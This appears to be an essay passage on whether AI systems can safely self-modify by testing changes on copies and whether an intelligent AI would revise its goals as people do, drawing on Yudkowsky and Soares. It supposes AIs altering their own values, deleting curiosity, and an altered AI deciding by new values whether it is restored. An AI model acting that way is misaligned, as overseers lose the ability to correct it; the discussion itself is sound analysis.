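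The ability to be copied is, for now, a difference in kind between machines and people. Completely undoing a change depends on it, because restoring an old version requires a saved copy. Suppose each of five promising changes carries a 10 per cent risk of ruin. A person who tries all five on themselves has only a 59 per cent chance of avoiding ruin. A machine can try each one on a separate copy and install only what worked. At worst, it will probably lose some copies, so it can run experiments that would be reckless for a person.

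The relevant difference is whether a system can be copied, and being a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. An AI whose abilities depended on the physical quirks of one chip could not test changes on an exact duplicate. If someone could scan a person's brain and run it on a computer, that person would have the same options as Suber's machine.

Copying also leaves two of the human problems unsolved. Restoring a machine doesn't repair the damage it did while it was altered, as Suber points out. Somebody also has to decide whether to restore it, and if the altered version decides, it will use its new values, as the middle-aged nobleman did.

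### Would an AI revise its goals because people do?

People sometimes revise their deepest goals after reflection, and some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to do the same. They point out that evolution gave people drives to survive and reproduce, yet people take vows of celibacy, fast for religious reasons and die for their country. If people can reject goals that evolution gave them by thinking about them, perhaps an AI could reject the goals its makers gave it. In the hopeful version of this argument, an AI with flawed goals would realize what its makers had intended and correct itself.

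The examples are weak evidence that people can abandon their own highest goals. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but few people have ever had this as a goal of their own. Someone who takes a vow of celibacy overcomes a strong urge, but usually does so for the sake of something else they value, such as serving God, without abandoning their highest goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People use the values they already have to reconsider their values. They would rather love a few children than spend their lives at sperm or egg donor clinics, although the clinics would spread their genes more widely. An AI would likewise use its own preferences to judge its preferences. If it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would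 see that keeping this preference leads to more such cheesecakes, and would find nothing to correct. But it would want to fix a habit of making wrong predictions, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal.

They also argue that reflection could lead an AI to remove good qualities it gained in training. Curiosity, for example, leads people to seek information before they know what it is for. An AI might calculate the value of information directly and delete its curiosity as a clumsy substitute. People tend to keep their curiosity because they have become fond of it, but an AI might not be fond of its own.

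This reply is a strong objection to the hopeful version, because understanding what its makers wanted doesn't give an AI a reason to want it too. People who learn that evolution "designed" them to reproduce don't start trying to have as many descendants as possible.

But the same text concedes that human goals can change at a deeper level. People who once saw no reason to care about slavery, because its victims were strangers, came to care about those victims. Someone who drives to the shops only to buy groceries may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away. In standard decision theory, new information changes which actions an agent prefers but not its utility function. Human minds do not separate means from ends so neatly, and *If Anyone Builds It* expects AI to be strange in its own ways.

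So the human example counts against the claim that an intelligent agent will never change its final goals, but how much depends on the agent's design. It gives little reason to expect change in a program that has an exact utility function and foresees the effects of its edits. A trained network may have no such function, and its means could turn into ends, as the drive to the shops does. Current language models also differ from people because their weights usually stay the same during use. A model might argue itself out of a goal in one conversation and begin the next with the goal intact, unless it keeps notes or its developers train it on what it wrote.

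We can infer much less from the human example about where such changes would lead. Yudkowsky and Soares believe an AI that starts with alien preferences will very probably end up with alien ones. They mention people who trace their whole outlook to a single thought at the age of five or six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day. A small accident early in an AI's reflection could matter just as much.

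But their conclusion depends on the standards an AI starts with. Language models learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their answers, so the standards they would use to revise themselves may be partly human. People, by contrast, evolved without being taught what evolution selected for or having their reasoning about it corrected. If human standards govern what an AI does, reflection might strengthen them. If the AI has only learned to describe them well, it could give a moving account of why slavery was wrong and then revise itself by some other standard.
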